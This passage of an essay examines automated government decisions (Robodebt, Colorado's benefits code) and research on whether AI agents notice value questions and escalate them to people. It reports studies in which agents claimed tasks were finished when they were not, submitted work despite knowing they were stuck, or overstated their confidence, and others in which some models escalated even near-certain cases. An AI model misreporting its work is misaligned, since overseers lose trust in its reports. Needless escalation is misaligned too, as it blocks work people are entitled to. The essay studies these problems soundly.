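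Calculating a debt from a person's income involves no discretion, so on that point Robodebt would have passed the 2004 test. But somebody had already made the value judgement that average income was good enough evidence for demanding money, and that people who disagreed should have to find payslips from years earlier. This is another case of inductive risk, and the people who bore it were often poor.

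In 2023, a Royal Commission into the scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The Attorney-General's Department's later consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, addresses both recommendations. Auditors examining the whole system could question its use of averages, which they would not do by reviewing individual sums.

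*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Keats Citron, describes a computer system that Colorado introduced in 2004 to decide who was eligible for benefits such as food stamps and medical cover. Programmers made mistakes in translating some 900 of the state's rules into code, which led the system to make hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions. For example, it denied medical cover to women with breast cancer because of income limits that no law had authorised.

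The legislature had settled the values here, and the officials who ran the system had no intention of changing them. But the rule applied to the women in practice was the one in the code. Citron objects partly on democratic grounds. An agency that changes a rule openly has to publish the change and let people comment, whereas a programmer can change it without realizing it and without anyone else noticing.

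Such a mistake can also occur in ordinary prose. The English summary of section 53e by Finland's patent and registration office, the PRH, joins the two options with "and" where the Act has "or". A programmer who followed the summary literally would require both conditions, which would waste officials' time on cases that the Act allows the machine to decide. In a rule about who gets medical cover, a mistaken "and" could deprive people of treatment.

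Citron recommends that agencies automate only policies that have gone through proper rulemaking, and that people make the decisions that require applying a standard. Her advice would have ruled out Robodebt's evidential shortcut, which had no proper legal basis. It would not by itself have prevented the errors in Colorado, where many of the published rules were sound but the code departed from them. Someone who knows the law has to test the code against it to catch such errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks agencies to do this, and to involve lawyers and the staff who run a programme as well as engineers.

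### Changing the rule and fixing the objective

AI systems make Colorado's problem more common, because their makers update them often and there may be no line of code that corresponds to a given rule. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American law specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. An agency would have to follow a legal procedure before making such an update. It would also keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

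A February 2026 version of the article went further on values, reserving value-laden trade-offs for democratic decision and warning of "values laundering". The term would apply to an agency that adopted a contested policy by choosing a model that produced it, then presented the policy as the model's finding.

Caputo's trigger for new procedures would catch some of this, but applying it also requires sorting technical changes from policy changes. Suppose an update makes a benefits model more accurate overall but causes it to wrongly reject more self-employed applicants. An engineer could call the update an improvement in applying the same rule, while a self-employed applicant could call it a new policy about who should bear the errors. The agency would have to choose a description before it knew whether the public had a right to comment.

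Even if the code matches the rule exactly, people are sometimes uncertain about what they ought to do, which Cox (2026) calls normative uncertainty in *Hardwiring Hercules?*. A self-driving car might predict precisely whom each possible crash would injure, and its owner might still not know which crash it should choose. Engineers usually have to give a machine an objective in advance, and Cox argues that this is dangerous when nobody is sure what the objective should be.

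The obvious response is to pick the most plausible objective and accept some mistakes. Cox replies that this ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an official is deciding whether to waive a debt. She is 60 per cent confident that people should repay whatever they owe, and on that view a waiver is slightly wrong, at −1. She gives 40 per cent to the view that the state must not push anyone into poverty, and on that view the waiver is very important, at +10. Weighing both views gives

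$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 10 = 3.4,$$

which favours the waiver. A machine that knew only the more plausible view would collect the debt.

Picking one objective can also violate dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option when another is at least as good on every view and better on some. Suppose a fast repayment plan and a slow one are equally good on the first view, but the slow one is better on the second. The machine might still choose the fast one. The dominance argument is stronger than the calculation with 3.4 because it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake on different moral views, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible.

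Cox doesn't conclude that people should always decide. Cox thinks normative uncertainty weakens a popular argument for human judges, which is that they can explain their decisions. A judge torn between two theories of punishment may reasonably choose a sentence that is tolerable on both, then write an opinion that relies on only one. The opinion wouldn't fully explain the sentence, even though the judge was honest and careful. If this is common, the objection that machines don't give the real reasons for their decisions also applies to judges.

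Cox's argument applies to Finland's processing rules and Germany's fixed fees, since both settle the machine's objective in advance. Legislatures can answer it, though, because unlike engineers they have the authority to choose an objective while citizens are still uncertain or divided. Fixed rules also let the thousands of people who receive similar bills know what to expect. Legislatures can allow for some of their own uncertainty by adding a hardship exemption, as Germany did with the broadcasting fee, but then a person has to read applications like the student's.

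## Whether language models notice value questions

A language model might recognise value questions that no statute or escalation rule lists, because it has been trained on a great deal of human writing about what is cruel, unfair or private. One example is the Californian benefit deadline that fell at four in the afternoon.

A model could have any one of three abilities without the others: naming moral features when asked, noticing them unasked, and stopping to consult a person about them. A model shown the plan for the deadline and asked which of its features matter morally might answer that midnight UTC is too early for people with jobs. An agent told only to set the deadline would have to notice that problem unasked while working on date formats, and it might then set the deadline anyway without consulting anyone. The routing proposal works only if agents both notice and stop, but researchers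 have mostly tested whether models can name moral features when asked.

### Stories that point to their own moral features

A typical test of moral judgement gives a model a short story and asks for a verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that such stories do much of the model's work for it. The people who write them usually

- keep only details whose moral importance is obvious;
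- choose words like "steal", "lie" and "save", which give away what is at stake;
- end with a dilemma and a forced choice;
- leave out striking but irrelevant details, such as the weather or brand names;
- rely on the reader to assume that a storyteller mentions only what matters.

A test story about the payment log might read, "An engineer secretly keeps customers' home addresses. Should he delete them?" The coding agent instead received a few thousand lines of code, a setting for how often to start a new log file, and a request to record failed payments.

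Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this help matters. The first used 12 stories from published test sets. Six models and 22 people without philosophical training listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task. From these choices the researchers estimated a score β for each model, with the human answers fixed at zero. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

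$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}.$$

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than people on any task, and four were better at identifying the features that mattered.

The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, so no model could have been trained on them. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant features with irrelevant detail. This time professional philosophers answered too. The table shows the scores for identifying features as the probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer. A dash means the model didn't differ significantly from people.

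| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |

Four of the six models did better than people on the old stories, but none did on the new stories, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse than people at weighting the features. None of the six differed significantly from people at giving reasons or drawing a conclusion, so the models' difficulty was in picking out what mattered. The philosophers did no better than anyone else.

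Gemini 1.5 Flash was nevertheless good at identifying what further information it needed. This is encouraging for escalation, because a model that can't identify which detail matters may still detect that it should request input.

These results are weaker than they look. The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story, so the models were not compared with typical human answers. The assessors judged which list was better without an answer key, and on average about 73 per cent of them agreed with the majority, when guessing would have produced a little over 60 per cent. The new stories also differed from the old ones in several ways at once, so it is hard to say whether the missing vocabulary or the added clutter made the models do worse. GPT-4o still did fairly well, but it was reading stories that GPT-4o had edited. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers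 have since replaced them several times.

### Distracting a model with a bad smell

Shoppers who smell cinnamon rolls are apparently more likely to help a stranger. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in models. They collected 60 distractors that were irrelevant to the question, half short stories and half pictures, with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant content. For example, a model might read about a foul smell, followed by the word "Later," and a choice between helping and ignoring a hit-and-run victim.

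For each such choice they measured how likely the model was to follow the relevant moral rule:

$$\text{MMAP} = \frac{p(a_f)}{p(a_f)+p(a_v)},$$

where $a_f$ is the action that follows the rule and $a_v$ the one that breaks it. In Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average, even when the right choice was obvious. Much of that drop had nothing to do with unpleasantness. In no model did unpleasant stories lower the figure by much more than ten points compared with neutral ones, so the small Llama model seems to have been thrown by having any extra story in front of it. Pictures had a similar but much weaker effect.

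Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect worse in two of them. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Three of the four main models were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, shifted less, and the stories produced no significant shift when it judged other people's conduct.

Shaw and colleagues measured models' choices and verdicts, but a model's verdict can change even when it has recognised what is at stake. The small Llama model may have recognised that the victim was hurt and driven on anyway. That would be a serious fault in a machine that makes the decision itself, but less serious if it only has to pass the question to a person.

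### MORPH-1K and the test of stability

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with some of the same distractors. Its test set, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in four settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

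The test doesn't need anyone to decide which features of a case are the right ones. It relies on invariance. If an addition to a story makes no moral difference, a sensitive model should list the same features with it and without it. The procedure goes like this:

1. A model lists every morally relevant feature of the clean case. It does this three times, and the researchers merge the lists.
2. It does the same for a noisy version, which contains an unrelated story, a scattering of irrelevant details or somebody else's chat history.
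3. A separate program turns each feature into a vector, a long row of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together.
4. The researchers match each feature in one list with its nearest neighbour in the other, and average the similarities.

If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists, the score from $A$ to $B$ is

$$S(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\cos(a,b),$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The researchers calculate it both ways round, since the lists can differ in length. To find out what a bad score looks like, they also compared each model's answers to pairs of unrelated cases. These floors ran from 0.57 to 0.69.

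All eight models scored well above the floors, with averages between 0.80 and 0.86. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. A model with only half a billion parameters scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least gross failures.

A model with a high similarity score could still overlook a small value question. Suppose it lists ten features of the clean case. In the noisy version it repeats nine of them, with a similarity of 0.9 each, and drops the tenth, whose nearest neighbour scores only 0.6. The average is 0.87, higher than any of the eight models scored, even if the dropped feature was the one that should have gone to a person. A floor based on unrelated cases is also easy to exceed, because two lists about the same hospital will resemble each other more than either resembles a list about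 a football club.

Stability is even weaker evidence of moral sensitivity when a model misses the same feature in both versions. Suppose a model reads the plan for the benefit deadline and lists "clear notice to applicants" and "equal treatment", then gives the same list when a paragraph about a picnic is added. It gets a perfect score for stability even though it missed the four o'clock closing time both times. Kilov and colleagues accept that invariance is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, and point out that a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would look perfectly stable.

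The MORPH-1K researchers assume that models do well on the clean cases, and cite earlier comparisons with people as evidence. But much of that evidence comes from stories written so that their moral features stand out, as do those of MORPH-1K's cases. The researchers scored each case with a dictionary of over 3,000 morally weighted words, rejected those with too little moral vocabulary, and favoured the clearest examples of each concern. They then added noise, which surrounded this vocabulary with other material. The cases in the 2025 experiment lacked this vocabulary, which is closer to what an agent faces in a software project.

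The three studies don't really contradict each other. The eight models in MORPH-1K were new ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at high effort, whereas most of the models swayed by unpleasant stories were small and answered without reasoning first. Current models may be much better at ignoring a foul smell in a story, but MORPH-1K wasn't designed to test whether they would find a moral feature that no word in the text points to.

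### Tips, fruit baskets and flights

In both of their studies, Kilov and his co-workers told the model that there were moral features to find, but an agent at work gets no such prompt. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) came closer to the agent's situation by giving models 30 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or correcting an email, that never mentioned values. They ran each task 100 times on six models and had a hundred Americans do the same tasks.

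On every task, at least some of the models differed significantly from the people. On 21 of the 30, all six did. A few examples:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market for \$50 or a chain store for \$45 | 76% chose the market | Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose it; the other five did so at most 5% of the time |
| Buy a battery for \$12.50 from a shop that sells customers' data, or for \$15 from one that doesn't | 70% paid more | All six always paid more |
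| Work out a restaurant bill with a tip | 19.1% tip on average | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Make an email more professional when its signature quotes the Quran | 46% kept the quotation | Gemini never kept it; Claude did 27% of the time; the other four always or nearly always did |

Calculating a tip involves a value judgement, even though it looks like arithmetic. The model has to choose a percentage before it can multiply, and that choice affects the waiter's income.

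A gap between models and people doesn't show that the models failed to notice a value question. A model that always pays extra for privacy may well have noticed that privacy was at stake. Matching the average person perfectly would not be good enough either. If three-quarters of people prefer the farmers' market, an assistant that always shops there is wrong for the remaining quarter, and choosing at random in the same proportion is no better. Arunasalam and colleagues think an assistant should follow the values of the person it is working for, which usually means asking them.

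The models hardly ever asked the user questions. GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally asked how much to tip or which shares interested the user, and no model gave any obvious warning that a task involved values. This is the most direct evidence here on whether models notice value questions without being prompted, and it is discouraging but thin. The researchers specified a machine-readable answer format, which left little room for a question. The survey also constrained people's answers, so nobody knows how many of them would have asked about the tip.

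Some of the apparent values may also have come from the order of the options. In the multiple-choice tasks, reordering the options substantially changed what all six models picked, so a model might have chosen a flight because it was listed first, not because of its carbon dioxide emissions. Most of the 30 tasks had no ordered options, though, and the models differed from people on those as well. The main data come from August and September 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

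### Values in ordinary conversations

Laboratory tasks might exaggerate how often values come up. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead studied 700,000 real conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025. A language model removed the conversations in which the answer relied mainly on facts, leaving 308,210, or 44 per cent. A model then identified the values in those that remained, counting any normative consideration that seemed to guide the answer, whether or not the answer stated it. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Values in the wild*, gives the example of a parent who asks how to look after a new baby. The reply can stress safety or convenience, and it will lean one way even if it mentions neither.

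The search found 3,307 different values, and only 1.4 per cent of these conversations had none. An agent that escalated whenever a value influenced its answer would stop in almost every conversation. But the most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency and clarity, which few users would want to discuss before getting a reply. The list also included "technical excellence". As with the insurer's fraud scores, only disputed values are worth asking about, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every value, disputed or not.

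The first step of the method may matter more for the routing proposal than the results do. To remove the factual conversations, a model sorted 700,000 of them into two groups, which is a rough version of the division the proposal needs. Human reviewers checked a sample and found the sorting 94 per cent accurate. That is a respectable score, but if the rate held throughout, about 42,000 conversations ended up in the wrong group.

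The sorting was easier than an agent's job in two respects. The model read whole conversations, including the answers, while an agent has to recognise a value question before it acts. The model was also told to look for value questions, which an agent would have to notice unprompted. An organisation could copy this setup by having a second model check whether each of an agent's decisions involves values, instead of relying on the agent to notice. The second model could still miss a case like the benefit deadline, because the line of code that sets it looks purely factual.

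### Bold and cautious programmers

Even the choice of an algorithm can depend on values. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) found this in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, a study of agents running on Claude Opus 5. Each agent worked on one of six programming tasks, such as packing circles into a square or playing a version of Tetris, and improved its own program over 15 sessions. It read a short statement of values at the start of each session. The "openness" version included the instruction to "prefer the bold transformation", while the "conservation" version favoured caution. Two more versions covered self-enhancement and its opposite. One control group got no values, and another got irrelevant text of about the same length. The researchers ran each version ten times on each task.

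Openness runs produced better programs than conservation runs. Across all the tasks, the chance that a random openness run outscored a random conservation run, minus the chance of the reverse, was 0.58. If there were no ties, openness won about 79 per cent of the time. On one task, which involved drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run. Every openness program for that task used one of two more adventurous search methods, while every conservation program kept searching column by column.

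The gap between the groups shrank when the agent had less to decide. In the game 2048, the average scores for the different statements were 1.81 standard deviations apart when agents could rewrite the whole program, and 0.70 when they could only adjust the settings of a fixed one. Not every difference came from values, though, because agents that could rewrite the whole program also scored significantly worse with irrelevant text than with no text.

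The experiment shows that the aim left the search method open and that the agent's disposition settled it. It doesn't show that choosing a search method is a moral decision, because "be bold" is closer to a working habit than a moral principle. The score didn't measure some of the consequences. On the polygon and circle tasks, reviewers (themselves language models) rated the openness programs as harder to maintain on average. A team that has to maintain the code for ten years might prefer the duller program with the lower score, but no one would be asked to make that choice if the programs were compared only by score.

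Liang and colleagues gave the agent a statement of values, so they measured how values affect its work, not whether it notices them. The coding agent that silently chose how long to keep personal data had no such statement and would have relied on whatever inclinations its training gave it. Cheong and colleagues list as an open research question when an agent should ask about such choices.

Good answers in a test are also a poor guide to how a model will act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models that did well on ordinary safety and judgement tests but misbehaved when they had autonomy and conflicting goals. In another study it covers, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with agents that could send email and run commands. In several cases, the agents reported a task as finished when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. An agent's report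 that no value question came up deserves similar suspicion. Separate tests are needed to find out whether agents stop once they have noticed a problem.

### The feature problem

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, that there is no general method for finding the morally relevant features of a situation. They call this the feature problem. If such a method existed, engineers could build it into an agent or check the agent against it.

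They distinguish predicting the judgements a population would make about a question from applying a moral theory, two abilities that tests tend not to separate. Applying a theory means producing a judgement together with a valid argument from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A model could do either without the other. For example, it might correctly predict that most people disapprove of reading a partner's messages but be unable to produce a utilitarian argument about it.

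The second task takes the relevant features as given, so someone has to supply them first. In one existing approach, researchers prompt a model to extract the important features from many variations of the same scenario. Kierans and colleagues say that this works in controlled settings but doesn't generalize to new situations, and that there is no unified computational account of how people identify relevant features that engineers could copy.

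They suggest writing out moral theories in a shared formal vocabulary, since many theories specify which features count. This would probably help with familiar features like promises and injuries. It would help less with the benefit deadline, because a theory can include the principle that everyone's interests matter equally, but no theory lists time zones as a relevant feature.

The same gap limits what any test can show. Kierans and colleagues point out that existing evaluations cover only the features their designers anticipated. A better test of noticing could give agents ordinary jobs with a moral problem hidden in the details, never mention ethics, leave room for questions, and count how often an agent raises the problem before it finishes. The result would be useful, but it would apply only to the kinds of problem the designers thought to hide, such as an awkward time zone, and they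 could have put those on the list too.

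## How escalation rules perform on ambiguous cases

A model can detect a value question and still proceed without human review. Escalation rules are meant to prevent this, and they can sometimes work even when the model fails to detect the question. For example, an agent that needs approval to delete any file will stop before deleting someone's family photographs, even if it has not identified them as photographs. Escalation rules have four main designs, which organisations often combine.

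### Four designs

A fixed list names the actions or topics on which an agent must always stop, such as sending money or opening medical records. People can read and test the list, and ordinary software can enforce it whether or not the model follows it. But the list covers only the cases its writers thought of.

A confidence threshold makes the agent stop when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set figure. This can work in situations nobody foresaw if the agent is unsure what to do, but an agent that is confident and wrong will carry on.

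Some systems use a separate classifier to predict whether a person should see each decision, so the working agent doesn't have to stop and ask. Most of these systems hand over whole cases. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a way to choose which parts of a case a person should judge, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference for peer review. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a rule picked three of them for human judgement. With human judgements on only those three, predictions of the reviewers' average score were almost as accurate as with human judgements on all ten. The result is probably optimistic, because another language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews.

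The rule favours human review of an aspect when human judgements of it vary in ways the model's scores don't capture and that variation helps predict the final score. One of the ten aspects is ethics and societal impact. If past reviewers seldom let ethics affect their scores, a rule fitted to those scores would rarely send it to a person, however serious the ethical problem in a particular paper.

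In the last design, the agent judges for itself when to stop, and its developers shape that judgement through training and written instructions. Such an agent could in principle respond to anything it understands, but nobody can predict exactly when it will stop.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, which are trained on it. It compares rules with judgement. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away, but they can give bad results in unforeseen situations. The document therefore reserves firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be very serious, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

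They also worry about what a model learns from a rule it doesn't understand. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when that wouldn't help the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. A rule that forced an agent to ask about trivial matters might have a similar effect, though they don't discuss that case.

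Claude's guidance on when to ask is brief. Claude should ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity", but it should not check in more than necessary on simple tasks. It should also avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them. The advice about ambiguity is sensible for a request with two obvious readings. It helps less with how long the coding agent keeps personal data, because a developer who never thought about the question won't have written anything ambiguous.

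Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their actions. The August 2026 changes to the specification described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as how models should talk to teenagers. A retention period is the kind of missing detail an agent would fill in, and choosing a long one has no immediate visible effect.

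Many developers put their own instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to behave in a particular project. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, searched for such files with ethical guidance, inspected 25 projects and chose six as illustrations. One file tells the agent to keep "the human in the loop" but doesn't specify when to involve anyone. Another supplies names such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel, and tells the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications get different outcomes. An agent can run that check, but almost any behaviour could pass for keeping a human in the loop.

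Treude and colleagues did not test whether agents follow these instructions, and six hand-picked examples can't show how common either kind is. The examples do suggest an alternative to escalation, which is for the team to settle value questions beforehand. One project requires its software to maximise accessibility. With a line like that, the coding agent would have had to support screen readers and would have had no reason to stop.

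### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Asking too often wastes people's time, so an escalation rule has to weigh interruptions against mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from the two costs. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of being right, $c_w$ the cost of acting wrongly and $c_\ell$ the cost of a person's review. Acting correctly costs nothing, so the expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,c_w$. Escalating costs $c_\ell$. The agent should therefore escalate when

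$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a mistake costs 50 and a review costs 5, the confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 5/50, or 90 per cent. An agent that is 85 per cent sure should ask for review, because acting has an expected cost of 7.5. At 95 per cent the expected cost is only 2.5, so it should carry on.

This works only if the agent knows how accurate it is. If it overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, it will act when its true chance is 80 per cent, accepting an expected cost of 10 to avoid a review that costs 5. The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets one case in twenty wrong, escalating costs 5 plus an expected 2.5, and the threshold drops to 85 per cent.

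A hotel that predicts cancellations could estimate both costs from its accounts. For a value-laden decision, setting the cost of a mistake is itself a value judgement, as it was for the insurer choosing a fraud threshold. The coding agent's choice of how long to keep home addresses is an example. A company that counts only its own expenses after a leak might put the cost of a bad choice at 20, which gives a threshold of 75 per cent. A company that considers a customer hiding from a violent former partner might put it at 5,000, which gives 99.9 per cent. An agent that is 95 per cent sure would act at the first company and ask a person at the second. The rule can't send the choice of cost to a person, because it can't send anything until that number is set.

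"Chance of being right" is also unclear when reasonable people disagree. A prediction that a guest will cancel is right if the guest cancels. But suppose a team has to decide whether to delay a release by a month to support screen readers. The agent's answer could count as right because

- most developers would give it;
- this team's manager would give it;
- it is what the team ought to do.

The agent might be 95 per cent sure what most developers would say but have no idea what the manager would say. Records of past decisions could improve both estimates, but the agent can't use them to work out how confident it should be about what the team ought to do. If the options are on a par, as Chang thinks some are, neither answer is right, so the formula has nothing to estimate.

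DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid the difficulty by defining the right answer as the one the human prefers. This definition makes $p$ measurable and suits an assistant choosing a film for its user. But an agent would also count as right if it correctly predicted that its employer would ignore blind customers, and the more certain it was of that prediction, the less reason it would have to ask.

### Missed questions and needless ones

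Even when a question has a definite answer, agents often fail to ask it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The researchers planted three to five gaps in each task by removing a necessary fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One query asked for "overcrowded" schools without defining the word. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information if they asked about one of the gaps.

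| Model | Gaps missed, databases | Needless questions, databases | Gaps missed, software | Needless questions, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

When given all the information, each model solved at least 86 per cent of the database tasks and 67 per cent of the software tasks within three attempts. When the models had to ask for it, the best results were 39.3 per cent on the database tasks and 9.4 per cent on the software tasks. The models could do the work, but they guessed when they should have asked. Newer models may do better.

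The figures for needless questions are probably too harsh, because the simulated colleague treated every question that wasn't about a planted gap as irrelevant. For example, an agent that asked whether customers had agreed to have their addresses logged would have been marked down, unless someone had planted that gap.

Trinh and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description. An organisation that sorts requests before work begins would therefore miss most gaps of this kind. Similarly, the coding agent's question about retention comes up only once it is writing the log.

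Even when a model notices a gap, it may not ask about it. In 45 per cent of Claude's failures to keep to what the user wanted, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a false belief without any sign of doubt.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found a similar pattern when agents met conflicting information. They picked questions that a model had answered confidently but wrongly from memory, then let it research the answers with tools such as web search. They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They use "escalation" to mean only that the final answer expresses some uncertainty, which is a weaker standard than requiring the agent to stop and ask.

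On one set of questions that require combining many documents, GPT-5 expressed doubt in 1.6 per cent of its wrong answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13.9 per cent. On a set of difficult web searches, Claude recognised conflicts very well while it worked, but expressed no doubt in any of its roughly fifty wrong answers. The most accurate systems tended to express doubt least often when they were wrong.

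These percentages are approximate, because a language model did the scoring and its scores matched the majority view of three people on only 72 per cent of a small sample of final answers. Sun and colleagues also counted warnings only on wrong answers, so they don't report how often warnings were needless, and a system that hedged every answer would have got a perfect score for escalation.

The third study measured how readily different models escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict four kinds of recorded human decision:

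- whether a hotel guest would cancel;
- whether a lender would approve a loan;
- whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic;
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

After each prediction, the model had to choose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen family, the smaller model acted more readily, with an estimate of 56 per cent compared with 81 per cent for the larger one. For two other models the estimate was over 100 per cent, so they would mostly have escalated even predictions that were almost certain to be right.

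A company that replaced its model with a larger one from the same family could therefore greatly change how many cases reach its staff, without changing its instructions. Models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy, doing so in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition that the researchers compared. Averages can hide large errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 per cent on average, close to the true 78, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

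### What made agents better at asking

Telling models how bad a mistake was compared with a review helped most when they also had time to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a mistake was four times as bad, so the best policy was to escalate whenever they were less than 75 per cent sure of being right. The table shows how often two models' choices matched this policy.

| Model | No help | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
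|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

The Qwen model's score rose to almost 100 per cent after training on worked examples of the cost calculation, even on the film task, which the training didn't include. But the prompt still gave the prediction's likely accuracy, $p$. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and at the four-to-one ratio it chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. It had learned to apply the cost rule but couldn't estimate $p$ reliably. A developer who uses an agent for new kinds of work won't usually have that figure either.

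Trinh and colleagues trained a different Qwen model by rewarding it for asking useful questions. It gained 0.3 for a question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for a useless question, and got a further reward for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks it found more of the gaps, and more of its questions were useful. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that models can learn when to ask in general and not just in one kind of work. Choosing the size of the rewards involves a value judgement, though, because it determines how many pointless interruptions a useful question is worth.

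A short instruction can also make a model flag uncertainty much more often. Sun and colleagues added a clause that told agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflict. On questions that combine many documents, the share of wrong answers that carried a warning rose from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent for GPT-5 and from 13.9 to 60.8 per cent for Claude, but GPT-5's accuracy score fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. Some of the extra warnings may also have been blanket hedging, which the researchers couldn't detect.

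### Tests with value conflicts

These results mostly concern missing or conflicting information. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a "single unambiguous resolution", which rules out questions on which reasonable people differ. One of their software tasks contains an instruction to keep the information in web links about where a visitor came from, and another to remove it. In a real company, the marketing department and customers who value their privacy could disagree about which to follow, but the benchmark gave the simulated colleague a fixed answer.

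Sun and colleagues left out ambiguous instructions partly because it is hard to say how an agent should handle them. The loan and toxicity tasks in *Act or Escalate?* involve values, but the models only had to predict what people had decided.

An appendix to *Act or Escalate?* comes closest of the three studies to testing value conflicts directly. Six models read dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one group of people or another. Each model predicted whom a particular person would choose to save, then decided whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The models escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the dilemmas, depending on the model and whether it had the statistical hint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this to show that the models recognised the uncertainty of ethical dilemmas.

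I think the result is weaker evidence about values than it looks. Some of these models escalated most decisions of any kind. The small Qwen model, which usually acted rather than escalating, escalated about 70 per cent of the dilemmas, but it predicted people's choices correctly only 52 to 61 per cent of the time. The cost rule favours escalation when a model is that inaccurate, whether the choice concerns pedestrians or films. Comparing the dilemmas with equally unpredictable choices between films would help show whether models escalate because of the moral stakes or because the choices are hard to predict.

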